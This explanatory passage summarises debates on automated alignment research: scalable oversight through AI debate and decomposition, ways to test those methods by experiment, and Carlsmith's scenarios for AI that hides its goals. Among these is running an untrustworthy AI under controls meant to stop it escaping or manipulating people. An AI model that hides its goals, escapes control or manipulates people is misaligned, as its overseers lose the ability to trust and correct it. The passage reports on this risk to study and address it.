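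Another approach, called scalable oversight, uses AI to help people judge research. Two AIs might debate whether a result is sound, or an AI might split a large question into smaller ones that a person can answer. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of untrained people could judge new work in string theory this way, however small the pieces. Bowkis and colleagues add that current methods have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated, which a safety assessment requires.

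Researchers can test both kinds of method by experiment. They can take a finished project that an AI has never seen and check whether non-experts reach the right conclusion with the AI's help. They can also have one team hide errors in a collection of papers and another team look for them, then count how many the second team misses.

Carlsmith sees three possibilities for AI that might be hiding its goals. The first systems able to do this research may not have hidden goals, and he thinks this is plausible if they resemble current models. If they do, developers may be able to detect and remove those goals. Failing that, developers could use an untrustworthy AI only for work they can check thoroughly, while preventing it from escaping or manipulating people. He calls this option "quite scary" and would want it to be temporary.

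Early success could make people less careful. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research over to AI may seem to go well at first but leave little room for error if it suddenly fails. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to slow capability research even if AI can do alignment research well. Developers would also have to give that research enough computing power, and OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly never received the computing power the company had promised it.
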